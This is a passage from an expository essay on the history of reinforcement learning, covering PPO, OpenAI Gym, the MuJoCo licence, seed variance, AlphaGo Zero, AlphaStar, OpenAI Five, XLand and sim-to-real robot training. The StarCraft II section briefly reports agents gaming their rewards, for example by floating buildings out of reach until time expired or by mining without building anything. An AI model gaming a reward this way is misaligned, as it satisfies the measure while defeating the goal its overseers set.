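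Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues at OpenAI published in 2017, gets most of TRPO's caution from a much simpler calculation. Let $r_t$ be the probability of an action under the new policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it, and let $A_t$ be the advantage, as before. PPO maximises the average of

$$\min\left(r_t A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(r_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\right)$$

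With $\epsilon = 0.2$, making a good action more than 1.2 times as likely as before does not increase the training objective any further, which removes the incentive for larger changes. This makes it safe to train on the same batch of experience several times before collecting more. In the paper's comparison, PPO was trained on seven MuJoCo tasks for a million steps each, with three runs per task. On a scale where the untrained policy scores 0 and the best result on each task scores 1, it averaged 0.82. Without the clipping it averaged −0.39, worse than no training, mainly because of a very poor result on a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah.

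In HalfCheetah, the controller makes a decision every 0.05 seconds, or every five physics steps, so a million decisions cover about 14 hours of simulated running. At the speed Todorov reported for his much more complicated humanoid, one processor core would compute the physics in a little over eight minutes. A faster engine would therefore not have saved researchers much time on these tasks.

### OpenAI Gym

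Two groups using the same fast engine can't compare scores directly if their simulated walkers differ in weight or earn reward differently. In *OpenAI Gym*, Brockman, Cheung and colleagues (2016) set out to combine the best features of earlier collections, including the Arcade Learning Environment and the RLLab continuous-control tasks, in one package that was as convenient as possible. It included Atari games, board games, small textbook problems and simulated robots in MuJoCo.

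The interface has two main commands for the loop of observation, action and reward. Calling `reset` starts a new attempt, and calling `step` carries out one action and returns the new observation, the reward and a flag that shows whether the attempt is over. The Arcade Learning Environment had already let one program play many games. With Gym, the same program could switch from Pong to a walking robot with few changes, although its policy had to suit the new kinds of observation and action.

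Brockman and colleagues chose to standardise the environment but not the agent, because some learning methods update after every step and others only after a large batch. They gave every environment a version number. If the behaviour of CartPole-v0 changed, it would become CartPole-v1, so that nobody would compare scores across the two. They also wanted researchers to report how much practice an algorithm needed, because with unlimited computing power the final score reflects the size of the computer more than the quality of the method.

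OpenAI put scoreboards on Gym's website but hoped for peer review more than competition. An RL agent practises in the same environment that later tests it, whereas an image recognition contest can hide the test pictures from contestants. OpenAI therefore asked people to submit a description of their method and a link to their code, so that others could judge whether they had merely tuned the method to the task.

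The interface remained in use after OpenAI lost interest in it. The non-profit Farama Foundation now maintains a successor, which *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes as a remedy for the same lack of standards. Gym spared each research group the work of building and matching environments for itself, but it did not make hard tasks learnable. Agents in OpenAI's Universe, which used the same interface, still failed.

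### The licence as evidence

Todorov's company, Roboti, sold the MuJoCo engine, and users needed an activation key. The old MuJoCo website dates the first commercial release to July 2015. In *An Open-Source Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning Environment for Robotic Manipulation with Pybullet*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2021) put the price of an institutional licence at $3,000 a year or more, which they said many small teams couldn't afford.

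MuJoCo's licence terms were an obstacle as well as its price. Researchers often run experiments inside containers, sealed packages of software that work the same way on any computer. *Comparing Popular Simulation Environments in the Scope of Robotics and Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that its researchers could not get the academic licence they needed to run MuJoCo in one. *Model-Augmented Q-learning* (2021) avoided MuJoCo altogether, on the grounds that a commercial benchmark hinders open research.

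This makes the licence a useful natural experiment. If access to MuJoCo was holding the field back, people without it should have achieved much less, and progress should have jumped when MuJoCo became free.

Neither seems to have happened. In 2017, about a year after Gym appeared, OpenAI responded to complaints about MuJoCo's licence by releasing Roboschool, which had free versions of eight MuJoCo tasks built on the open-source engine Bullet. By then, students could also get free MuJoCo licences for personal and class work. In 2019 OpenAI retired Roboschool and pointed users to PyBullet, which makes the same engine easy to use from Python.

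To test PyBullet as a substitute for MuJoCo, Yang and colleagues rebuilt four of Gym's robot-arm tasks in it: reaching for a point, pushing a block, sliding a puck to a target beyond the arm's reach, and picking up a block and placing it. They trained DDPG, combined with a technique for learning from failed attempts, on both engines with the same settings. Averaged over four runs, the success rates were almost identical, and the training code needed no changes. The team used one workstation with a single graphics card.

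They also built harder tasks, such as stacking blocks or opening a chest and putting blocks inside, with a reward only at the end. The same agent learned nothing. When the team let it start with easier goals, it learned to open the chest but still couldn't complete the task. The team had a free, working environment but no algorithm that could learn these tasks in it.

OpenAI had changed the tasks in the free substitutes to make the movements more realistic, with a heavier four-legged Ant and a different energy penalty for the Humanoid, so scores from the free and paid versions were not comparable. The licence therefore divided researchers between two versions of a test that was valuable mainly because everyone shared it. Someone who worked only in PyBullet could do good research but had trouble showing that it beat the published results.

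DeepMind bought MuJoCo in October 2021 and made it free, and in May 2022 *Open-sourcing MuJoCo* (Tassa and Tunyasuvunakool, 2022) announced that the full code was public. After that, a student with a laptop could run the standard tasks, and anyone could read or change the physics. But TRPO, DDPG and PPO all date from the years when MuJoCo was paid software, and no comparable burst of new algorithms followed its release. TechTalks' *What MuJoCo’s acquisition means for DeepMind’s AI & robotics research* (2021) adds that licence fees were very small next to the cost of computing, citing a robot hand that OpenAI trained on around 30,000 processor cores. Although the fee was a barrier for some people, it probably did little to slow the field as a whole.

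### Random seeds and random search

Because researchers were using the same simulated walkers, they could check each other's results, and they found embarrassing problems. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Henderson, Islam and colleagues tested four algorithms, including TRPO, DDPG and PPO, mostly on HalfCheetah and a one-legged robot called Hopper. They ran each experiment five times with different random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the network's starting values and the actions it tries, and it shouldn't affect which algorithm is better.

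"Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters" (2017) ran TRPO ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the random seed. It then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The two learning curves were so far apart that a standard statistical test treated them as different. Different published implementations of one algorithm also gave very different results. An apparent improvement in a paper from this period could therefore have come from lucky seeds or from details of the code that the paper didn't mention.

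More runs would have helped, and these tasks needed little enough compute to allow them. But *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) found that five or fewer runs had been common since DQN. As benchmarks required more compute, researchers had less reason to repeat experiments.

The second warning concerned the tasks. *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, published in 2018 by Horia Mania, Aurelia Guy and Benjamin Recht, used a policy with no hidden layers. The policy multiplied each observation by a table of numbers to get the motor forces. In Hopper, each observation contains 11 numbers and there are three motors, so the table held 33 numbers.

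Their program made small random changes to the table, testing each change both added and subtracted. It compared the total rewards and shifted the table towards the changes that had done better. With a few refinements, such as rescaling the observations, it needed as little practice on the MuJoCo walking tasks as the best deep RL methods. It also used at least 15 times less computation than the fastest competitor. This made it practical to test hundreds of seeds, and the results varied widely here too.

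A likely reason is that the walking tasks required very little. OpenAI had noted in its Roboschool announcement that policies in Gym's walkers learned one repeating cycle of movement and never encountered most other situations, so a small push often knocked the robot over. In Roboschool's new tasks, the humanoid had to chase a moving flag while flying cubes hit it. A fixed table of numbers can produce a steady gait on flat ground, but it is probably much less able to produce the right response to a fall.

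The result also shows that simulated walking did not require deep networks. Random search is decades old, so a group in 2012 with MuJoCo, a multi-core computer and the right refinements could perhaps have matched the results of 2017. That would make a fast engine that simulates contact well more of a bottleneck here than the emulator was for Atari. The refinements may only seem obvious in hindsight, though, and Mania and colleagues had the advantage of working on tasks that others had already shown to be learnable.

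### Engines in 2025 and 2026

Researchers responded partly with better tests. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) offered a second set of MuJoCo tasks, with a common structure and rewards that are easier to interpret. The bigger change since then has been in hardware. MuJoCo originally ran only on ordinary processors. According to MuJoCo's *Changelog* (2023), version 3.0 added MJX, a module that runs on graphics chips and Google's own AI chips at millions of steps per second. This lets thousands of simulated robots practise at once.

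MuJoCo Warp is a newer version of MuJoCo for NVIDIA's graphics chips. It is part of Newton, an open-source engine that NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research built. The Linux Foundation (2025), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, accepted Newton on 29 September 2025, so no single company owns it as Roboti once owned MuJoCo. Çelebi (2026) reported the first stable release, Newton 1.0, on 17 March 2026 and wrote that manufacturers were already using it for assembly work.

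According to the Newton release notes, MuJoCo Warp runs 252 times as fast as MJX on walking tasks and 475 times as fast on object-handling tasks, using one of NVIDIA's professional graphics cards. These are the makers' own figures, and MJX is a favorable comparison because it was not designed specifically for NVIDIA's chips. The advantage over PhysX, NVIDIA's established engine, was far smaller. NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* reports that the earlier test version was up to 65% faster than PhysX on tasks where a robot moves objects within its hand.

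Newton can also simulate things that the 2012 engine could not. Users can combine several solvers, the parts of an engine that calculate motion, in one scene. One solver handles cloth, and another represents material as moving points, which suits substances that flow or crumble. NVIDIA's *Announcing Newton, an Open-Source Physics Engine for Robotics Simulation* mentions food among the soft objects Newton can model. A robot in one solver can push on material in another. Newton can also calculate how a small change in a setting, such as friction, would alter the outcome, which helps users fit the simulation to measurements.

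Disney contributed a solver called Kamino, which handles mechanisms whose parts form closed loops, as in many robot hands and legs. MuJoCo's designers had avoided tracking each body part separately, but Kamino goes back to it because joint angles, which describe a branching body well, are awkward to use when the branches join up again.

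## Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2: ready-made games and large computing budgets

Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2 already had rules and expert players to measure a program against, unlike MuJoCo's walkers. Between 2016 and 2019, learning programs reached professional level or better in all three games, with far more computing power than DQN had used.

### Backgammon and self-play

All three efforts relied on self-play, in which a program plays both sides of a game and learns from the results. Self-play requires only the rules of the game, not a human opponent. Gerald Tesauro of IBM used it in the early 1990s to train the backgammon program TD-Gammon, some 20 years before DQN.

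*Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) describes a neural network that estimates the outcome of a backgammon game from the current position. On each turn the program scores every legal move and plays the best one. Training shifts the estimate for each position towards the estimate for the next, and the final estimate towards the actual result. After 200,000 games, a network given only the positions of the pieces was about as strong as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from recorded expert games. A version that also used some hand-designed features and a short search lost a 40-game session to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by one point.

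Backgammon suits this method unusually well. The dice force the program into varied positions, and because pieces mostly move forward, even two random players eventually finish a game. Pollack and Blair (1998) showed how much this helps by using a far cruder learning method in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy*. Their program made random changes to a network, played the changed version against the original, and moved the original slightly towards the changed version if the changed version won. After 100,000 rounds, the network won 40% of its games against a moderately good program that Tesauro had trained on expert preferences.

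When trained against a weak fixed opponent, the network learned quickly and then slowed down, while against a strong one it learned very slowly at first because it hardly ever won. Self-play worked better than either because the opponent was always about as good as the learner, which automatically keeps the task at the right difficulty.

The rules of Go were just as freely available, but early self-play Go programs reached only a weak amateur level, so an environment alone was not enough to produce strong play.

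### AlphaGo Zero

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19 by 19 grid to surround territory, with about 250 legal moves to choose from each turn. DeepMind's early AlphaGo programs learned first from human games and then from self-play, and one of them beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes AlphaGo Zero, which used no human games.

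Its network has two outputs. For any position it gives each move a probability $P$, and it gives the position a value $v$ between −1 for a certain loss and 1 for a certain win. Before each move, the program runs 1,600 simulations of how the game might continue. This is called Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly takes the move with the highest

$$Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

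Here $Q$ is the average value of the positions that move $a$ has led to so far, $N$ is the number of times the search has tried the move, and $c$ sets how much the search explores. Suppose the search has made 100 visits to a position and $c$ is 1. A move with $Q = 0.1$, a probability of 0.5 and 60 visits scores about 0.18. Another with $Q = 0$, a probability of 0.2 and 3 visits scores 0.5, so the search tries it next. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for all the moves that led there.

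The search usually finds better moves than the network would pick alone, so the network can learn from it. Training minimises

$$(z-v)^2 - \sum_a \pi_a \log p_a$$

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term moves the value $v$ towards the game's result $z$, which is 1 or −1. The second moves the network's probabilities $p$ towards $\pi$, the search's preferences. Early in a game, a move that received half the visits has a $\pi$ of 0.5. A better network makes the next search stronger, and as DeepMind (2017) explained when it announced the program, the quality of the games improves with each round. Go has no dice, so AlphaGo Zero adds its own randomness, mainly by choosing each of the first 30 moves by chance in proportion to the visits.

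In three days, the program played 4.9 million games against itself while 64 graphics chips trained the network. It then won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used the same method but started from human games and had some hand-designed features.

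Most of this computing went into the search, in which the network repeatedly evaluated new positions, and almost none went into the environment. *OpenAI Five* (OpenAI, 2018) puts one step of a Go engine at nanoseconds, while each of AlphaGo Zero's simulations took about a quarter of a millisecond. If a game lasts about 150 moves, the three-day run needed more than a trillion simulations, and the program must have been playing over a thousand games at once. Training used only about 1.4 billion positions.

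Silver and colleagues separated the effect of network design from that of data by training several designs on the same fixed set of self-play games. A newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, on which a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. Combining two separate networks into one added about 600 more, so design alone accounted for an improvement of some 1,200 points. The researchers also trained a network of AlphaGo Zero's design to predict human moves. It predicted them better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

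*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes a related program, AlphaZero, which applied the same general method to chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go. Board games provided a ready-made environment, so the pace of progress depended on computing power and algorithms.

### StarCraft II and its replays

The company Blizzard Entertainment owns StarCraft II. Each player collects resources, builds a base and an army, and tries to destroy the opponent's buildings, while seeing only the parts of the map near their own units. Researchers had worked on the original StarCraft for years through a different interface, but even amateurs could beat the best programs.

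In 2017 Blizzard and DeepMind released tools for AI research on StarCraft II (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017). Blizzard supplied a Linux version that runs without the usual graphics, and an interface through which programs can start games, read their state and send commands. DeepMind's PySC2 software shows an agent simplified maps of features such as terrain height and unit type, and lets it choose from about 300 kinds of command. The release also included seven small practice games and a growing collection of replays (recordings of matches between people). The first experiments used 800,000 replays.

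The environment worked well enough to show how weak the agents were. A single copy of a full match ran at 200 to 700 game steps a second, roughly 10 to 30 times normal speed. The agents trained for the equivalent of nearly seven years of play but never beat the game's easiest built-in opponent. The most successful one avoided losing by lifting its buildings into the air, out of the opponent's reach, until time ran out. When the reward was the game's running score instead of the result, most agents let their workers keep mining and built nothing.

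Two years later, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league of human players. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) reports that AlphaStar's training began with imitation learning on the replays, which alone produced an agent rated above 84% of human players.

RL then improved the agent, but random exploration works poorly in StarCraft. A policy that has learned to fight well with ground units loses more often when it builds aircraft clumsily, and it would need thousands of suitable actions in a row to discover that aircraft can be useful. DeepMind therefore kept using the replays during RL. It rewarded agents for following strategies taken from human games and penalized them for moving too far from the imitation policy.

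Plain self-play also risks going in circles, because strategy A may beat B, B beat C, and C beat A. AlphaStar's solution was a league with three kinds of agent:

- Main agents play against themselves and against past versions of everyone in the league, especially those that beat them often.
- Main exploiters play only against the current main agents, to find their weaknesses.
- League exploiters look for weaknesses that the whole league shares.

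The league had 12 agents, and DeepMind trained each one on 32 of Google's AI chips for 44 days. DeepMind limited how fast AlphaStar could act and made it move a camera around the map as people do. Playing anonymously online, the final agents ranked above 99.8% of players. After 27 days of training, the same agents had been in the top 0.5%, so longer training in the same game helped. Opponents didn't know they were playing AlphaStar and couldn't study it for weaknesses, so these results don't show how it would do against someone who could.

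A set of smaller experiments, on one map with less training, measured what the human recordings contributed.

| Use of human replays | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the imitation policy | 1,020 |
| The same, with a penalty for moving away from that policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for following human strategies | 1,540 |

On this scale, the game's "very easy" built-in opponent is rated 418. An agent trained with the league's methods but no human data was still worse than that opponent, much like the agents of 2017. Adding both kinds of exploiter to a league of main agents raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,824, a large gain but much smaller than the gain from the replays.

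DeepMind needed access to StarCraft II, which Blizzard could have withheld. But access alone achieved little, and replays of people's games were at least as important. These also came from Blizzard, whose online service had recorded them for players. They gave DeepMind an enormous set of demonstrations that nobody had to be paid to make.

### OpenAI Five

Dota 2 is a game for two teams of five, in which each player controls a "hero" and tries to destroy the other team's base. A match lasts about 45 minutes, during which each of OpenAI's agents makes about 20,000 decisions. OpenAI Five used no human replays. Five copies of one network controlled the five heroes and trained with PPO, playing 80% of their games against the latest version of the network and 20% against older versions.

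OpenAI helped the agents in other ways. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019), people familiar with the game chose gains to include in the reward, such as collecting gold and killing enemy heroes. Hand-written scripts controlled which items the agents bought. The matches used only 17 of the game's 117 heroes and excluded items that let a player control several units at once.

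Like DeepMind, OpenAI relied on the game's publisher. Valve's interface for computer players let OpenAI Five read the game as about 20,000 numbers. OpenAI estimated that just drawing the game's images for the agents to read instead would have taken thousands of graphics chips. Valve also updated the game about every two weeks, sometimes changing the rules, and OpenAI had to keep up if it wanted fair matches against people. One update reached the agent only eight days before its most important match. To handle such changes, OpenAI developed methods it called surgery, which adapted a trained network to a changed game or a larger design without training it again from scratch.

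Dota 2's publisher gave permission to use the game as a training environment, but training on it at OpenAI's scale also took a large computing budget. The game's rules run to hundreds of thousands of lines of code, and each step takes milliseconds to compute, compared with nanoseconds for Go. In June 2018 OpenAI was using 128,000 processor cores and 256 graphics chips to produce 180 years of play a day, equivalent to about 66,000 matches running constantly at normal speed.

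OpenAI Five lost to professionals at Valve's annual championship in August 2018. On 13 April 2019 it beat OG, the reigning world champions, 2–0. *OpenAI Five defeats Dota 2 world champions* (OpenAI, 2019) reports that the system had by then played about 45,000 years of Dota over ten months. It then won 99.4% of 7,257 games against the public. OpenAI counted games that people abandoned as wins, but without them the figure is still about 99%.

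OpenAI credited the improvement since August to eight times as much training computation, and said it had expected to need new algorithms but had needed scale instead. A later experiment makes me doubt that scale explains so much. Berner and colleagues trained a new agent, called Rerun, from scratch using the final versions of the game, code and network design. Rerun used about 150 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations a second for a day), compared with about 770 for the original. It won more than 98% of its games against the agent that had defeated OG.

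If the 2018 agent had used an eighth of the final total, it had used about 100 petaflop/s-days. Rerun needed around 50% more than that to beat the agent that had defeated the champions. Much of the original computing had gone into training with unfinished code and an interface that kept changing. Rerun's result shows that a well-prepared environment and training system can save a great deal of computing, though it doesn't mean that OpenAI could have done the whole project with a fifth as much, because Rerun benefited from what the team had learned in those ten months.

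Berner and colleagues also measured how much scale sped up training. Processing eight times as much experience in each update made early training about 2.5 times as fast. This required both more game-playing machines and more training chips, so it can't show which of the two was scarcer. Their test of reusing experience gives better evidence on that question. When the system used each piece of experience two or three times instead of once, learning took about twice as long, and with eight uses the agent might never have learned to play competently. Extra training on old games could not replace new ones. The supply of games therefore limited training, but OpenAI could increase it by renting more processors.

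### Why the skills stayed in their games

None of these agents could do much outside its own game. OpenAI Five's network received numbers describing heroes and buildings and could output only Dota commands. It had no input for a goal, because the goal never changed. Training rewarded whatever won that game and did not favour knowledge that would be useful elsewhere.

The limits were visible even within Dota 2. OpenAI spent several weeks training with up to 25 heroes, and its agents reached about the 95th percentile of players with the new heroes, well short of professional level. However, OpenAI Five could play alongside human teammates without having trained with any. OpenAI also used the same training system to train a robot hand in simulation, but it had to train the robot's policy from scratch.

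DeepMind responded by putting many tasks inside one environment. A game engine is the software that handles a game's graphics, movement and physics, and developers can use the same engine to build many different games. DeepMind Lab used the engine of the shooter Quake III to create three-dimensional mazes and other tasks that an agent sees in first person. XLand, built with the Unity engine, went much further by generating tasks automatically.

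In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) assemble each XLand task from a landscape, a game and the other players. The landscapes consist of tiles and ramps, and a 9-by-9 grid allows more than $10^{16}$ layouts. Goals combine simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow pyramid, and about 200 such conditions give more than $10^{37}$ two-player games. In hide and seek, for example, one player's goal is to see the opponent, and the other's is not to be seen. The agent receives its current goal as an input, unlike OpenAI Five.

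XLand's games are less varied than their number suggests, since they all rearrange the same few shapes, colours and actions. Most of them are also poor training material at any given moment. Choosing tasks at random worked much worse than continually changing the mix according to how well the agents were doing. The supply of tasks was almost unlimited, so selecting useful ones became harder than producing them.

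After training on 700,000 games, the agent was tested on 11,746 generated tasks and 42 designed by hand, including forms of capture the flag and hide and seek that it had never played. It scored some reward on every test task that a person could solve. This is a weak test, because an agent scores if it meets its goal even for a moment, but a policy that knew only one game would not have passed it. The agent sometimes moved objects around by trial and error until it detected that it had met its goal. Half an hour of extra training on a new task, equivalent to about 154 days of play, could greatly improve its performance, while agents that started from scratch often learned nothing. Training on varied games therefore produced skills that carried over, at least to tasks made from the same parts.

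### The problem problem

XLand was one attempt to solve the problem of finding an endless supply of useful tasks, which Leibo, Hughes and colleagues (2019) call the "problem problem" in *Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction*. They imagine someone playing Go alone, trying to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best solution is to put stones all along the edge of the board, and a player who finds it has nothing left to learn. With an opponent, each good strategy gives the other player a new problem to solve. Leibo and colleagues call the resulting series of challenges an autocurriculum.

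Pollack and Blair's backgammon experiments support this idea, and AlphaGo Zero is probably its best example. But AlphaStar's results show that competition alone may not lead an agent to the useful parts of a complicated game, at least with a practical amount of training. Competition also makes the opponent harder without changing the game, so an agent that only plays Go won't learn to cook or keep accounts. XLand could vary the game too, but only by combining conditions its designers had written. Researchers have since tried using neural networks to generate whole game worlds, and have trained Minecraft agents inside them.

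Most work outside games also lacks exact rules that a program can simulate with little computing. Tesauro warned in 1995 that applications such as robot control and financial trading might lose a great advantage of games, the ability to simulate the entire environment. A trading program may have only a fixed record of past prices to learn from, rather than the unlimited new games available to a backgammon program. Tesauro suggested starting with problems where simulation could cover most of the environment, such as planning a robot's path.

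## Walking robots and robot hands: when training in simulation works on real machines

Tesauro's warning applied to some robots much more than to others. By 2019, researchers could train a four-legged robot to walk in a simulator and then run the same policy on the real machine without further training, which is called sim-to-real transfer. That year OpenAI used it to make a robot hand solve a Rubik's cube, but the hand needed far more simulated practice and still failed most of the time on the hardest scrambles. Both projects used fast rigid-body simulators and closely related learning methods (TRPO for the legs and PPO for the hand), so the difference probably lies in the tasks.

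### The reality gap

A network can do well in a simulator and fail completely outside it. In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) trained a network on computer-generated images to estimate a cube's orientation. Its error was about 4 degrees on generated images and 129 degrees on real ones, about as bad as random guessing.

*Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) calls such differences between a simulator and a real machine the reality gap. The gap affects movement as well as vision. A simulated motor can deliver the requested force at once, but in a real one the request passes through several layers of software, and the force through gears and sometimes a spring.

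Hwangbo and colleagues say that correcting a simulator by measuring the real machine is cumbersome and often impossible, because some important quantities, such as the internal state of a motor, can't be measured directly.

Domain randomisation accepts that the simulator is wrong and varies it. Let $\lambda$ be a list of physical settings, such as friction, weight and motor delay. Ordinary training uses one fixed $\lambda$. With domain randomisation, the simulator draws a new $\lambda$ from a range $P$ for each rollout, and training looks for the policy that does best on average:

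$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{\lambda \sim P}\left[ R(\pi_\theta, \lambda) \right]$$

Here $R$ is the total reward that policy $\pi_\theta$ earns under settings $\lambda$. If the range of settings is wide enough, the real machine will probably behave like one of the simulated ones. The same idea works for images. When Akkaya and colleagues varied the lighting, colours and camera positions, the error rose to 6.5 degrees on rendered images but fell to 7.8 degrees on real ones.

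The drawback is that the policy becomes cautious, like a person who takes short, flat steps on both carpet and ice because they don't know which one they are on. A student policy partly avoids this by inferring what the floor is like. Researchers first train a teacher policy in the simulator with information that no real robot has, such as the exact friction under each foot. They then train the student to choose the same actions from recent sensor readings alone. This is possible because the readings reflect the friction. For example, a foot slides further than usual after a push if the floor is slippery. This is imitation learning, and it can be set up like DAgger, except that the expert is another network, which can label millions of situations at almost no cost.

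### Four minutes of motor data

Hwangbo and colleagues worked with ANYmal, a dog-sized robot weighing 32 kg. Its body was easy to simulate because it consists of rigid parts joined by good bearings. The 12 motors were hard to simulate because each drives its joint through a spring and several control programs. An earlier attempt to model them used equations with nearly a hundred parameters.

The team replaced the equations with a small neural network. They made the real robot step on the spot at various speeds, pushed it about by hand, and recorded each joint 400 times a second. Because the 12 motors are identical, less than four minutes of recording gave over a million examples. The network learned to predict a motor's turning force from the joint's distance from its commanded position and its speed, both at that moment and over the previous 0.02 seconds. During walking, its predictions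 were off by about 1 newton-metre, while a model that assumed perfect motors was off by nearly 6.

The team then trained walking policies in three versions of the simulator. One used the learned motor model, one assumed perfect motors, and one modelled the motors with equations that the team had tuned for more than a week. Policies trained with the perfect motors or the tuned equations could not take a single step on the real robot without falling. The body, the contact physics and the learning algorithm were the same in all three versions, so the motor model explained the failures. The team also randomised the simulator modestly, with 30 versions of ANYmal whose parts varied in weight by up to 15%, and added noise to the sensor readings.

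The policy trained with the learned motor model followed random joystick commands for five minutes without falling. A second policy, trained for speed, ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than ANYmal's previous record. A third got the robot back on its feet from all nine positions the team tried, including one almost upside down. The policies kept working for over three months while the robot wore down and the team changed its parts.

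All this ran on one desktop computer. Learning to walk took nine days of simulated practice, or about four hours of real time, and learning to get up took 79 simulated days, or about 11 hours. The simulator could run roughly a thousand times faster than real time, so it could have simulated the nine days in about 13 minutes. Most of the four hours must have been spent choosing actions and updating the policy, so a faster physics engine alone would not have helped much.

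Robots can also learn to walk without simulation. In *Learning to Walk via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Haarnoja, Ha and colleagues (2018) trained Minitaur, another four-legged robot, by trial and error on the machine itself, using an algorithm that needed only a modest number of attempts. They note that RL usually requires researchers to try many settings before one works, and that extensive trial and error can damage a legged robot, a risk that simulation avoids.

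### Thousands of robots on one graphics chip

Usually, a computer's main processor calculates the physics while a graphics chip runs and trains the network, so data has to travel between them at every step. That transfer can take up to 50 times as long as the graphics chip's own work. NVIDIA's simulator Isaac Gym does both on the graphics chip, which removes the transfer.

In *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021) used it to train 4,096 ANYmals together. After each robot had made 24 decisions, PPO updated the shared policy, and this cycle repeated 1,500 times. The robots made about 147 million decisions in total, equivalent to 34 days of walking, in less than 20 minutes on a single workstation graphics card. Earlier policies for rough ground had taken 12 to 120 hours to train. On flat ground, the new method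 needed less than four minutes.

The simulated ground contained slopes, stairs, rough patches and obstacles, arranged in levels of increasing difficulty, as in a computer game. Stairs, for example, had 5 cm steps at the lowest level and 20 cm steps at the highest. A robot moved up a level if it walked off the edge of its 8-metre square, and down a level if it covered less than half the distance it was told to. This kept every robot on ground it could only just manage. The team also varied the friction, shoved the robots every ten seconds and reused the idea of a learned motor model.

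In simulation, the policy climbed 20 cm stairs almost every time. The real ANYmal also walked up and down stairs and over obstacles, but Rudin and colleagues give no success rate for the real robot. They had to limit its speed to 0.6 metres per second because errors in its laser-scanned map of the ground caused trouble at higher speeds. They hoped to add a student policy, which another team had already used to make ANYmal very robust to bad maps.

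More computing power provided more experience because the same chip ran the simulator and the training. Rudin and colleagues processed about 123,000 steps a second, compared with roughly 17,000 for Hwangbo and colleagues. Once somebody has written a simulator like this, getting more practice only requires more chips. The speed mostly helped the researchers. ANYmal could already walk in 2019, but a team that gets a result in 20 minutes can try dozens of rewards and settings in a day.

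Adding more robots eventually stopped helping. If the amount of data per update stays fixed, adding robots means fewer consecutive decisions from each. PPO learned badly with fewer than about 25 decisions per robot, or half a second of walking, probably because the effects of an action rarely appear in such a short time. The gain in speed also levelled off beyond about 4,000 robots.

Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues (2026) went much further in *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* by also increasing the data per update. They studied why PPO often stops improving however long it trains. Each batch of practice gives only a rough estimate of how the policy should change. If the policy moves too far on each estimate, it keeps jumping around a good solution without settling on it. More parallel environments make the estimate more accurate and keep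 the policy closer to its earlier versions for a given amount of data.

The main tests were in Kinetix, a two-dimensional physics world that generates its own tasks. With the standard settings, which use about 2,000 parallel environments, progress stopped before 10 billion steps. With over a million environments on 128 chips, the policy was still improving at a trillion steps. In a set of simulated robotics tasks, changing one setting back to its default made PPO much better at using extra environments. These results show that PPO can use far more simulated experience than people had thought, but none of the tests involved a real robot, so they don't show that the extra experience transfers to real machines.

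Walking robots have continued to improve. In *ANYmal Parkour* (2023), the real robot climbs onto a platform 0.9 metres high, although the 2019 version's legs were about 0.55 metres long. A network chooses between separately trained skills, such as walking and climbing, as the robot crosses an obstacle course.

Two-legged robots took longer. In 2021 Wojciech Zaremba, who had led OpenAI's robotics team, complained that people had been making humanoids walk in the MuJoCo simulator for years and that "none of it works in reality". His complaint was already a little out of date, because other researchers had that year trained Cassie, a robot with two legs and no upper body, to climb stairs without seeing them. In November 2026, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, NVIDIA, 2026) described simulation as the long-established way to teach robots to walk and delicate handwork as the new frontier.

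### The Rubik's cube hand

OpenAI's hand had five fingers and 20 motor-driven joints. Standard software worked out which faces of the cube to turn, so the policy had to learn only how to turn the top face and how to flip the cube to bring another face to the top. Three cameras tracked the cube's position, and a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips. In most tests, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned.

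Akkaya and colleagues built the cube in MuJoCo from 26 rigid pieces, with 66 degrees of freedom. The first version jammed so easily that they had to bevel the edges of the pieces. Real cubes also flex and catch, and the team saw no way to copy one accurately. They made only a rough attempt to match its friction and relied on randomisation for the rest.

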